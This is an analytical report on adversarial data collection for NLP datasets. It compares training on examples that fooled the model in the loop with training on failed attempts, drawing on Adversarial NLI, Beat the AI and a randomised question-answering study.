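# Does adversarial data collection help because people try to fool the model, or because they succeed?

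## What is adversarial data collection, and what happens to the attempts that fail?

In adversarial data collection, people write examples for a machine learning dataset while interacting with a model, and they earn a reward when it answers wrongly. In standard collection, people write examples for the same task without interacting with a model. Researchers have used the adversarial method mostly for language tasks, such as question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They use the examples to train new models, to test them, or both.

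The model that writers try to fool is called the model in the loop, and it may differ from the model that researchers later train on the data. An attempt succeeds if the model in the loop gets the example wrong and fails if it gets the example right. Usually, most attempts fail. A team might throw these away because it thinks models have little to learn from an example that a model could already handle. Or it might train on them because it thinks people who are trying to outwit a model write more useful examples than people who are not, even when the examples don't fool it.

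### Why ordinary datasets misled researchers

The method grew out of a problem with standard datasets, which is easiest to see in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model must decide whether a sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from a given text (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The text is called the premise or context. For two large standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote one hypothesis for each premise that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

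Choosing the right label should require both sentences. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%. The classifier probably did well because workers had fallen into habits that let them write quickly. To produce a contradiction, they often added a negation, so words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction whatever the premise. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". They made neutral sentences longer by adding a purpose or a cause.

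These habits also inflated the scores of serious models. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three well-regarded NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that labels can also be predicted from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses. In question answering, a model can often find the answer by looking for the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question or, if the question begins with "when",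 for the only date.

Trying to fool a live model gives writers a reason to break such habits. If the model treats "never" as a sign of contradiction, a writer is more likely to fool it with a contradiction that lacks the word or a true statement that contains it.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a writer receives the target label "contradiction" and this invented passage: "The lighthouse at Harwick opened in 1871. A storm wrecked its lamp room in 1903, and the town rebuilt it in 1905. The last keeper left in 1962, when engineers automated the light." The writer's task is to write a hypothesis that contradicts the passage but that the model will label as something else.

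The writer begins with "The lighthouse never had a keeper." The screen shows the probability that the model assigns to each label, and contradiction is at 97%, so the attempt fails. Suspecting that "never" was too strong a hint, the writer tries a sentence with no negation word, "The town left the lamp room in ruins after the storm." The model still assigns contradiction 81%, so this attempt fails too. The third attempt is "Keepers worked in the rebuilt lamp room for more than sixty years." The passage allows 57 years at most, from 1905 to 1962, so the sentence is false, but seeing that requires subtraction. The model labels it "neutral", so the writer has succeeded, provided the example passes a check.

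In verification, other people label the example again to check the writer's label. This is needed because a mistaken label looks the same as a success. Suppose the writer had submitted "The keepers disliked the new lamp room" as a contradiction. The model would probably have correctly answered "neutral", and the software would have recorded that the writer had fooled it. Wrong or disputable labels like this are called label noise.

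Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used roughly this procedure in *Adversarial NLI* to collect three rounds of data. Writers had five tries per passage and label in the first round and ten in the later ones. Two verifiers checked each apparent success, with a third to break ties, and writers received a bonus for successes that passed. After each round, the team trained a new model on existing datasets and the data collected so far, and writers tried to fool that model in the next round.

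Question answering needs one more step, because two answers can differ in wording and both be acceptable. The writer composes a question and highlights the answer in the passage, and the software compares this reference answer with the model's. The two common scores are exact match (EM), which is the share of answers identical to the reference, and F1, which measures word overlap. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model returns "New York City", then P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, but the exact match is zero. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, counted any F1 above 40% as a win for the model, which would include this answer. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) used the same threshold in *On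 the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, a randomised study. They paid writers $0.75 for five questions and another $0.15 for each one that fooled the model, so a writer who fooled it every time earned $1.50.

The fooling rate is the share of attempts that the model in the loop gets wrong. In Adversarial NLI, it was 18.5% before verification and 9.5% after, so only about half of the apparent successes were verified as errors. In Beat the AI, writers fooled BiDAF, an older question-answering model, 59.4% of the time and the stronger RoBERTa 44.0% of the time. As models improve, a team that keeps only successes pays for more work that it does not use.

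### From Build It Break It to Dynabench

Paying people to find a model's mistakes is older than the current language models. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked workers to look for "unknown unknowns", errors that a model's owners do not know to expect. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 shared task, Build It Break It, The Language Edition, which borrowed the format of a computer-security contest. Teams of "builders" made language systems, and teams of "breakers" wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping that a system would get one right and the other wrong. One example pairs "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", since a crude system may take "mad" for a complaint. The breakers had seen sample output from the systems but had no live model to probe. In *Build it Break it Fix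 it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) replaced the teams with crowdworkers who tried to slip offensive messages past a working classifier, and retrained the classifier after each round. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) then introduced a web platform where people could probe live models for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform so that outside researchers could set up their own tasks. By July 2022 the method had its own workshop, *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), where the keynote speaker Sam Bowman argued that such data can be useful for training but makes poor fixed benchmarks.

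### Two choices, four kinds of dataset

The phrase "adversarial data" covers two decisions that are easy to confuse. The team decides whether writers face a model while they work, and whether to select examples because some model got them wrong. These decisions are independent, so there are four kinds of dataset.

| | Team keeps examples whatever a model answered | Team keeps only examples that a model got wrong |
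|---|---|---|
| **Writers face no model** | Standard | Standard, then filtered |
| **Writers try to fool a live model** | Mixed adversarial | Success-only adversarial |

Bartolo and colleagues distinguish adversarial filtering, which usually happens after the writing is over, from collection with a model in the loop, where writers can use the model's answers to plan their next attempt. The hard part of the test set for SNLI, a standard dataset, was made by filtering. Its writers never interacted with a model, and Gururangan and colleagues later used a classifier to separate out the hard examples. When a model is in the loop, a mixed set draws on all adversarial attempts, while a success-only set keeps only those that fooled the model.

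In the lighthouse example, a mixed set could contain all three hypotheses, while a success-only set would contain only the one about sixty years. The model got the second hypothesis right, but the writer had dropped the word "never" because the first attempt failed. Someone working without a model wouldn't have had that reason to change it. If trying to fool a model improves what people write, some of the improvement should be found in failed attempts like this one.

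The table also shows which comparisons can separate the two choices. Standard and mixed datasets differ only in how people wrote the examples, while mixed and success-only datasets differ only in which examples were kept. Standard and success-only datasets differ in both ways, so either could explain a difference in results. Dinan and colleagues made this last comparison, using 3,000 offensive messages collected with no model to beat and 3,000 that had got past the classifier. Kaushik and colleagues built three of the four kinds of dataset, all but the filtered one. Their mixed sets contain both successes and failures, and they did not train on failures alone, which would have been the most direct way to find out how much failures help.

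### What projects did with their failures

Some projects exclude failed attempts from the data. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 96,567 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. The model BiDAF ran in the background while workers wrote, and they could submit only questions that it answered wrongly. Bartolo and colleagues had their writers try again until they beat the model, and kept only the questions that succeeded. Dua and colleagues said they used BiDAF to teach workers to avoid easy questions. Such a lesson would affect everything a worker wrote afterwards, including the rejected drafts.

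Nie and colleagues put failed attempts into the training set without verifying them, but included only verified successes in the development and test sets. More than four fifths of the attempts had failed, so failures make up most of the training data. The team argued that examples collected in this way "can still prove useful" even when they neither fooled the model nor were verified.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) went further in the same direction with a hate-speech dataset of about 41,000 entries, which trained annotators wrote over four rounds. The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last, but the team also kept the entries that failed and split each round's entries among training, development and test sets. The dataset does not fit neatly into the table because annotators produced half of the entries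 in the last three rounds by making small changes to other entries, without feedback from the model.

Cost is one reason the choice to keep or delete failed attempts matters. Kiela and colleagues put the price of an Adversarial NLI example at close to $1.00, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and expected prices to rise as models became harder to fool. If failed attempts are good training data, a team that deletes them wastes much of what it paid for. If they are not, keeping them adds examples that a model learns little from and, in cases like Adversarial NLI, that nobody has checked.

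To find out whether fooling the model matters, researchers train models on different sets and compare their scores, and the answer can depend on the test. An adversarial test set consists of examples chosen because some model got them wrong. An out-of-domain test set takes its examples from a different source than the training data, and they need not be adversarial. Two teams using different tasks and tests reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Kaushik and colleagues suggested that the adversarial process, regardless of its outcome, "might matter more than successfully fooling a model". Nie and colleagues found that examples that had fooled the model and passed verification were "much more valuable than the unverified examples".

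## What did the randomised question-answering study find?

When two datasets come from different workers or different source texts, either difference can explain why one trains better models. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to write questions with or without a model in the loop. They wanted to know whether adversarial data improves a question-answering model's performance on material unlike its training data, and whether it works better alone or added to an existing dataset. They also asked how much of any effect comes from the way people write when they are trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeed.

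### How the team collected the questions

The passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs Google search questions with Wikipedia text that answers them. The team kept 23,100 question-answer pairs whose passage was the first 100 words of an article, then picked 10,000 of those passages at random. Short passages kept the work manageable, and the opening of an article usually contains enough facts for several questions.

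People tried to fool BERT and ELECTRA, two general-purpose language models that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on the 23,100 pairs. On new questions from the same source, BERT gave exactly the reference answer 73.1% of the time and ELECTRA 74.2%. Neither model changed during the study, so the results cover only one round of adversarial collection.

The team randomly assigned each of the 741 question writers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool ELECTRA, or to write with no model. All three groups had the same passages, the same base pay and nearly the same instructions. For each passage, a writer composed five questions and highlighted the answers. In the two adversarial groups, writers earned a bonus for each question on which the model's F1 score was below 40%.

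Other workers then checked about 20% of the questions. If they judged at least a fifth of a writer's examples incorrect, the team discarded everything that person had written. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions, or about 50,000 per group.

### How the team matched the training sets

The team built three training sets of equal size from the same passages, because using every question from the BERT group would have given that model more data than one trained on the successes alone. When a writer fooled BERT with k of the five questions on a passage, the success-only set received those k questions. The mixed set received k questions chosen at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The standard set received k of the five questions that someone working without a model had written about the same passage. The team left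 out passages on which BERT had answered all five adversarial questions correctly.

Suppose a writer fooled BERT with two out of five questions about a passage. Each set then gets two questions about that passage. The mixed set has a 10% chance of getting both successes, a 60% chance of one success and one failure, and a 30% chance of two failures.

This procedure gave three training sets of 11,330 questions each for the BERT group and three of 14,556 each for the ELECTRA group. The team then fine-tuned BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on each set, so the model being trained was not always the one that writers had faced.

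The team tested the trained models on held-out questions from the study and on the three adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI*, whose writers had tried to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. For out-of-domain tests, it used twelve datasets from MRQA, a collection that puts existing question-answering datasets into a common format. These include biomedical questions (BioASQ), school science textbooks (TextbookQA), news stories (NewsQA) and trivia (TriviaQA).

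### Mixed sets usually beat success-only sets

RoBERTa's results are the clearest because its scores varied least across repeated training runs. The table shows its exact match scores after training on questions from the BERT group, with the spread across those runs. The first test contains *Beat the AI* questions that people wrote to fool RoBERTa. SQuAD contains questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles without a model, and DROP contains questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic.

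| Training set | *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa in the loop | SQuAD | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only | 21.9 ± 1.6 | 60.0 ± 0.6 | 34.1 ± 2.5 |
| Mixed | 21.3 ± 1.3 | 65.4 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 2.2 |
| Standard | 12.8 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 24.4 ± 2.2 |

On the adversarial test, the success-only and mixed sets scored too close together to separate, and both scored far higher than standard data. On SQuAD, the mixed set beat the success-only set by 5.4 points and came within a point of standard data. On DROP, the mixed set scored highest.

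RoBERTa scored higher on all twelve out-of-domain tests when trained on mixed rather than success-only data, by an average of 4.6 points. The same was true of the other two models when the team trained them on questions from the BERT group, with an average advantage of 6.7 points for BERT and about 5 for ELECTRA. On the *Beat the AI* tests, mixed data led to higher scores in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, shown in the table, success-only data led by 0.6 points.

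Success-only training gave little or no advantage even on held-out questions that had fooled BERT, the same kind of question it trains on. RoBERTa scored 49.2% on them after success-only training and 48.0% after training on the mixed set. BERT and ELECTRA scored higher after training on the mixed set, but their scores varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much.

The main exception was ELECTRA when trained on the questions that people had written to fool it. It did better with the success-only set than with the mixed set on ten of the twelve out-of-domain tests. Perhaps a model gains more from questions that fooled it than from questions that fooled another model. But that explanation doesn't fit BERT, which was also trained on questions written to fool it and did better with the mixed set on all twelve tests.

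The published significance tests compare adversarial data with standard data, but not mixed data with success-only data, the comparison that matters most for deciding what to do with failed attempts. For RoBERTa, many of the gaps between mixed and success-only data are several times larger than the spread between runs, so chance in training is unlikely to explain them. But the wins in all 36 comparisons are weaker evidence than wins in 36 separate experiments would be, because every comparison uses the same success-only set and the same mixed set. Repeated training runs don't measure how much the scores would change if other people had written the questions.

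BERT's results also varied widely between runs when it was trained only on successes. Its SQuAD score averaged 42.6% with a spread of 7.6 points, compared with spreads of 2.6 points for the mixed set and 0.4 for the standard set. A team that trained BERT only once on the successes could have badly misjudged their value as training data.

### Standard data won most of the non-adversarial tests

DROP is an adversarial test as well as an out-of-domain one, because its writers could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong, so the comparisons below exclude it. On each of the eleven other out-of-domain tests, all three models scored higher with standard data than with the success-only set. Standard data also beat the mixed set in 31 of 33 comparisons. Both exceptions were for RoBERTa, which scored 2.1 points higher with the mixed set on RACE, a set of school examination questions, and 0.2 points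 higher on Natural Questions. Averaged over the eleven tests, RoBERTa scored 2.6 points higher with standard data than with the mixed set.

Adversarial data may have had a large advantage on DROP because it gave models more practice with numerical reasoning, which DROP tests. Kaushik and colleagues sorted samples of their questions with an existing taxonomy of question types, and found that more of the adversarial questions required numerical reasoning. Writers may have noticed that the models were bad with numbers and asked about them more often. The extra practice is useful if users will ask about numbers, but it is a narrower benefit than a general improvement in reading.

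The shift in question types might also explain part of the loss on other tests. Writers with no model ask whatever comes to mind about a passage, as many of SQuAD's question writers did, while writers who earn a bonus for model errors have a reason to repeat the kinds of question that cause them. Because the training set has only 11,330 questions, adding more about awkward numbers leaves room for fewer of other kinds.

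Few teams would train a question-answering model on adversarial data alone, so the researchers also added each set to the 23,100 original pairs. The ranking hardly changed. For BERT and RoBERTa, the mixed set still beat the success-only set on all twelve out-of-domain tests. Standard data still beat the mixed set on ten of the tests for BERT and on nine for RoBERTa. On the *Beat the AI* questions written to fool it, RoBERTa scored 25.2% with the successes added, 24.6% with the mixed set and 16.1% with standard data. The published ELECTRA scores are of little use here because those for the original pairs plus successes match the BERT scores almost exactly on eleven of the twelve tests, which looks like a copying error.

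In these runs, adding the successes usually helped BERT but hurt RoBERTa, which already did fairly well without them. Trained on the original pairs alone, RoBERTa scored 61.9% on SQuAD and 47.5% on TriviaQA. Adding the successes, 11,330 questions that had each fooled BERT, lowered those scores to 58.2% and 38.8%, and RoBERTa did worse on ten of the twelve tests. Adding the mixed set raised six of its scores and lowered six, while adding standard data raised eight. BERT had started from much lower scores, such as 32.5% on SQuAD, and adding the successes helped it on ten tests.

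### Would more rounds have changed the result?

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that standard data had done better because the question-answering study stopped after one round. They tested this on NLI, with two labels (entailed or not entailed) and ten paragraphs from old books. Three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds. One group had no model, another faced a model that never changed, and the third faced a model that the team retrained after every round. At least three other workers labelled every hypothesis, and the team kept those with enough agreement, whether or not they had fooled a model. In this report's terms, both adversarial datasets were mixed but verified.

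NLI researchers wrote a test set of about 1,000 examples for the same ten paragraphs, with no model in the loop. After the first four rounds, models trained on standard data were the most accurate. Their accuracy then levelled off while the others kept improving, and by the end the models trained on data collected with the regularly updated opponent made 26% fewer errors than the standard-data models. Even the opponent that never changed gave better final results than no opponent, so updating the opponent cannot be the whole explanation.

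The amount of writing per passage may matter more. Each group in this experiment wrote 1,100 hypotheses about every paragraph, while a passage in the question-answering study supplied at most five questions to a training set. People who write about the same paragraph hundreds of times without feedback probably start to repeat themselves, and trying to fool a model gives them a reason to look for something new. Wallace and colleagues did find that the adversarial hypotheses were more varied in wording and sentence structure. Their result shows that standard data doesn't always lead to better performance on non-adversarial tests. It does not overturn the out-of-domain result, because their training and test examples concerned the same ten paragraphs.

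### How many questions in the mixed set had fooled the model?

Kaushik and colleagues took the results as a sign that the adversarial process "might matter more" than success. But the matching procedure fills the mixed set with successful attempts, and their interpretation would follow most easily if the set consisted largely of failed ones.

To see why, return to a passage on which k of five questions fooled BERT. The mixed set takes k questions at random, and each has a k/5 chance of being a success. On average, the passage therefore adds k × k/5 = k²/5 successes. Adding up all the passages and dividing by the total number of questions gives the expected share of successes in the mixed set:

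share = Σk² / (5 × Σk)

Here Σ means the sum over all passages in the set. Squaring gives extra weight to passages with many successes. Suppose a mixed set is built from two passages, one with a single success and one with four. On average, (1 + 16)/5 = 3.4 of its five questions are successes, or 68%, although the writers fooled the model with only five of the ten questions they wrote about these passages, or 50%.

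The paper does not report k for each passage, but the total numbers of questions and passages give a lower limit on the share. For a given total over n passages, Σk² is smallest when every passage has the same k, so Σk² is at least (Σk)²/n and the share is at least Σk/(5n). Each BERT set has 13,590 questions, including those held out for validation and testing. They cover at most 5,460 passages, the sum of the numbers for the training, validation and test parts, since a passage may appear in more than one part. The lower limit is 13,590/(5 × 5,460), or 49.8%. For ELECTRA, 17,468 questions over at most 6,629 passages give 52.7%. At least about half of each mixed set should therefore have fooled the model in the loop.

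The limit is higher if we count only the questions used for training. If the mixed set included three training questions about a passage, the person writing questions about that passage must have had at least three successes, so the same formula still gives a minimum. In the BERT group, 11,330 training questions covered 3,412 passages, so the expected share is at least 66%. In the ELECTRA group, 14,556 questions covered 3,925 passages, so it is at least 74%.

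The test scores give a rough check on how many questions fooled the model. The BERT model that writers had tried to fool gave exactly the reference answer to 29.6% of the questions in the mixed test set, so at most about 70% of them had fooled it. If the training questions were similar, about two thirds of them had fooled BERT.

The study therefore compares a success-only set with a mixed set that is itself perhaps 67% successes. The two sets also share many questions, because the success-only set contains every success from each passage. In the ELECTRA group, probably no more than about a quarter of the mixed training questions were failures. The reversal in ELECTRA's own results thus depends on a fairly small part of its training data, which is a reason to interpret it cautiously.

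Real projects often have a very different ratio of failed to successful attempts. In Adversarial NLI, more than four fifths of the attempts failed. The question-answering results don't show that a training set with so many failures would work as well as one in which failures make up a third.

### Other differences between the sets

The failures in the mixed set were also an unusual selection, because a passage entered the BERT sets only if someone had fooled BERT on it. At least 4,540 of the 10,000 passages contributed no questions. The mixed set therefore leaves out the attempts of people who wrote five questions about a passage and never fooled the model. A team that keeps every question would have to train on those too.

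This selection weakens the random assignment. Someone in the BERT group who never fooled the model has no questions in any of the BERT sets. A similarly skilled person in the no-model group can still have many questions included, because their selection depended on how someone else did on the same passage. The adversarial and standard sets therefore differ both in which writers they represent and in what those writers were asked to do. The comparison between mixed and success-only data is less affected, since both draw on the same people and passages.

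Even with perfect randomisation, the study could not isolate the effect of trying to fool a model. Writers in the adversarial groups saw a model's answers, read slightly different instructions and could double their pay. Writers with no model received no bonus for a difficult or unusual question. Some of the apparent effect of competing with a model could therefore come from the extra pay. A group that earned bonuses for good questions without facing a model would have helped to separate the two effects.

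The label checks also covered only about a fifth of the questions, so some apparent successes in fooling the model were probably labelling errors, and the success-only set may have done worse partly because more of its answers were wrong.

### How much of the inference survives?

The study's strongest evidence is against keeping only successes. The team replaced roughly a third of the successes in the BERT data with failures from the same passages, without changing the size of the set, and all three models improved on every out-of-domain test. If successes had been the only useful part of the data, scores should have fallen. In practice, keeping failures would also give a team more data than deleting them, an advantage the study removed by keeping the sets the same size. The ELECTRA exception means the improvement is not certain for every model and set of questions.

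It is harder to say why the failures helped. They may have helped because their writers were trying to outwit a model, as the team suggested, or because they were ordinary questions that made an unusual training set more typical. The scores on most non-adversarial tests fit the second explanation well. Success-only data did worst, mixed data did better and standard data did best, as one would expect if each success made the training set a little less like the tests.

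The comparison between mixed and standard data gives better evidence that the process has an effect. These sets were almost equally difficult for the original models. The BERT model in the loop answered 29.6% of the mixed test questions exactly right and 32.5% of the standard ones. For a RoBERTa model trained on the same original pairs, the figures were 28.6% and 32.7%. Yet when RoBERTa was trained on the mixed set, it scored 8.5 points higher than when trained on standard data on the *Beat the AI* questions written to fool RoBERTa, and 13.7 points higher on DROP, but lower on most other tests. A small difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain such large gaps in opposite directions. People who faced a model, with its feedback and bonus, apparently wrote questions that differed in more than difficulty.

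It is less clear whether the failures share in that difference. Suppose RoBERTa learned no more about adversarial questions from them than from standard data, and its score depended linearly on the share of successes. Replacing a third of the successes should then have lowered its score on the *Beat the AI* questions written to fool it from 21.9% to about 19%. The score fell only to 21.3%, which suggests that RoBERTa learned something similar from the failures and the successes. But models usually learn less from each additional example of the same kind, so two thirds of the successes could have produced most of the gain even if the failures had added nothing.

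## Why did the language-inference studies seem to point both ways?

The question-answering results support training on failed attempts as well as successes, but Adversarial NLI seems to support training on successes alone. Nie and colleagues found that, in equal amounts, examples that had fooled the model and passed verification were far more useful for training than unverified ones. Yet Wallace and colleagues, who worked on the same task, kept adversarial examples whether or not they had fooled a model, and eventually trained better models than they could with standard data.

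These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nie and colleagues tested their models on examples that had fooled a model, which favours training data selected in the same way. Wallace and colleagues used a test that experts had written without a model, but they compared adversarial data with standard data, not examples that fooled the model with examples that failed to.

### Two results from one dataset

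The writers for Adversarial NLI faced a stronger model in each round. Round one used BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Round two used RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and the examples from round one. Round three added the examples from round two to RoBERTa's training data and gave writers passages from news, fiction, debates and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. In the last two rounds, the software picked one of several versions of RoBERTa at random for each try, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single version. Writers needed an average of 3.4 tries to produce a verified error in round one and 6.4 in each of the later rounds.

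Nie and colleagues then trained models on equally large sets of verified successes, unverified examples, and the two combined. In the later rounds, models trained on unverified examples did no better than chance, which is about 33% because the three labels are about equally common in the tests.

Another experiment with the same dataset makes the unverified examples look more useful. The team replaced part of a training set drawn from SNLI and MultiNLI with an equal number of examples from Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on round one, from 26.1% to 42.9% on round two and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round three. Its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed.

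Few of the examples the team swapped in were verified successes. Either those few had a large effect, or the unverified examples had some effect too.

### What counted as unverified

Besides the failed attempts, which nobody checked, the training set included some examples on which verifiers had rejected the writer's label. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the team used the example only for training. It discarded examples on which nobody agreed.

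"Unverified" therefore mostly means that the writer failed to fool the model. It doesn't mean that the label is especially doubtful, since the writer and the model chose it independently, although both could be mistaken.

Nie and colleagues published the share of verified successes among all the examples they collected. The share in the training set is lower, because 6,400 of the verified successes went into the development and test sets. The dataset has 169,265 examples, of which 9.52%, or about 16,100, are verified successes. Subtracting 6,400 leaves about 9,700 for training, or 6% of the 162,865 training examples. The same calculation for each round gives the last column of this table.

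| Round | Fooling rate before verification | Fooling rate after verification | Training examples | Verified successes in training (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5% | 18.2% | 16,946 | 1,440 (8.5%) |
| 2 | 16.5% | 8.0% | 45,460 | 1,820 (4.0%) |
| 3 | 17.4% | 8.6% | 100,459 | 6,440 (6.4%) |
| All | 18.5% | 9.5% | 162,865 | 9,700 (6.0%) |

An early release of the data included the model's answer to each example. In a notebook for a Stanford course, Potts (2020) counted how often that answer differed from the label. In the development sets it differed every time, as it should if those sets contain only successful attempts to fool the model. In the training set it differed in 17.9% of examples from round one, 6.8% from round two and 8.4% from round three, or 8.9% overall.

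The 8.9% is higher than 6%, probably because it includes examples on which verifiers overruled the writer. Suppose a writer aimed for a contradiction, the model answered "neutral" and two verifiers chose "entailment". Both human labels differ from the model's answer, so Potts's count would include the example as a success whichever label the team kept, even though the writer was wrong. The 8.9% is therefore an upper limit on the share of verified successes.

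Failed attempts make up roughly 85% to 91% of the training set. The lower figure comes from the model's published success rate, and the higher one from the share of training examples whose label matches the model's answer.

Later users of the dataset can easily miss that the model in the loop answered most of the training examples correctly. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), for instance, lists them all as "human adversarial examples". The documentation for the current release, from Nie and colleagues, shows a premise, a hypothesis, a label and a reason, but no model answer. The reason may be a usable substitute, because writers had to explain why an example was difficult only after they had fooled the model. Only some of the training examples have a reason, and those are probably the ones that appeared to fool the model.

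### Why the tests favoured successes

The verified and unverified examples differed in more than whether they fooled the model. People had checked the labels of only the verified examples. The failed attempts may also have been more repetitive, because a writer could try up to ten hypotheses for the same passage and label, and up to nine could fail before one succeeded. A random sample of failures might then contain fewer distinct ideas than a same-sized sample of successes.

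The sets were also fairly small, with perhaps 10,000 examples each at most, because the team kept them equal in size and could use no more unverified examples than it had verified ones. The chance-level scores might be partly due to how little data the models had.

The choice of test probably matters more than any of these. Suppose writers produce 100 hypotheses that contain the word "never", and the model in the loop labels all of them as contradictions. If 90 do contradict their passages, those 90 are failed attempts to fool the model, and the other ten are successes.

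A model trained on the failures will learn that "never" signals a contradiction, so in a test made only of successes it will get every sentence with "never" wrong. A model trained on the successes will learn the opposite rule and avoid that mistake. Yet across all 100 hypotheses, the rule learned from the failures is right 90 times, and the opposite rule is right at most ten times. Real models learn more than one word's association with a label, so the effect would be less extreme, but a test made only of successes would still favour training on successes.

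Someone who knew only BERT's answers could even beat chance on the round-one test. BERT, the model in the loop, got every example wrong, so they could rule out one of the three labels each time, guess between the other two, and be right about half the time. A training set of successes contains the same pattern, because its labels always differ from the answers of the model in the loop, whereas the labels in a set of failures always match them.

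The published test scores depend strongly on which model the writers were trying to fool. This table gives accuracy on each round's test set and on one part of MultiNLI.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MultiNLI (the model in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: the same, FEVER and round 1 (the model in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
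| RoBERTa: the same and round 2 (the model in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa: all of these and round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa scores about four points higher than BERT on MultiNLI. But when both had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored well below chance, and lower than BERT, on rounds two and three, where writers were trying to fool RoBERTa. The RoBERTa models used to collect those rounds did not score exactly zero on them, because each test example had fooled only one of several versions. Nie and colleagues concluded that writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

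Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on the Adversarial NLI development sets. On rounds two and three, most models scored at about chance, and the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, did better. RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance, even though it was a new copy trained on different data from the one that writers had tried to fool, so the weaknesses they found evidently remained after retraining.

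The penalty can arise even when nobody is trying to fool a model. Phang and colleagues also ran a filter called AFLite on ordinary test sets, including those for SNLI and MultiNLI. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the text, removes the examples that they usually get right, and repeats. Most of the 18 models they tested scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples that remained after filtering with the strongest model's representations.

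When the filter used the same pretrained model that was being tested, that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The writers of these examples had not interacted with a model, so selection alone must have caused the drop. Human annotators also agreed less often on the examples that survived the filter.

Phang and colleagues were cautious about extending this to data that people write to fool a model, because only two of the models they tested, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, had also been used as the model in the loop. They also found that adversarial tests were harder for every model but that stronger models still tended to do better, so such tests do measure some real ability. Their experiments did not vary the training data. The claim that training on successes gains from the same bias is therefore an inference from how the training and test sets are made, though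 it is hard to see how it could gain nothing.

Selection can also change the kinds of reasoning a test requires. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert classify all 3,200 development examples by the reasoning they require. Numerical reasoning mattered in 40.8% of examples from round one, 38.5% from round two and 20.3% from round three. Over the same rounds, the share involving "basic" inferences, a group that includes negation, comparison, and cause and effect, grew from 31.4% to 50.2%.

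Williams and colleagues suggested that BERT was bad with numbers, so many examples involving numbers fooled it in round one. Later models had trained on those examples and were harder to fool with numbers. If so, training on the examples that fooled the model in a given round helps on that round's test partly because they contain more of the kinds of problem found in the test.

However, the change in passages is another possible explanation. More than 70% of the passages behind the development examples contained numbers in the first two rounds, but only 42% did in round three. Numerical reasoning became only slightly less common between rounds one and two, which both used Wikipedia.

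Label errors probably don't explain the low scores on these tests. The expert disagreed with the label in only 3.3% of examples from round one, 2.5% from round two and 2.2% from round three, so the verifiers seem to have checked the labels well.

Researchers still use these tests. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), for instance, uses round three to study how language models learn from examples in a prompt. The bias should matter less for newer models, because the people who wrote the Adversarial NLI examples were not trying to fool them. It matters a great deal when a study compares training data using the same models and tests as the original project.

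### How much did the swap really improve?

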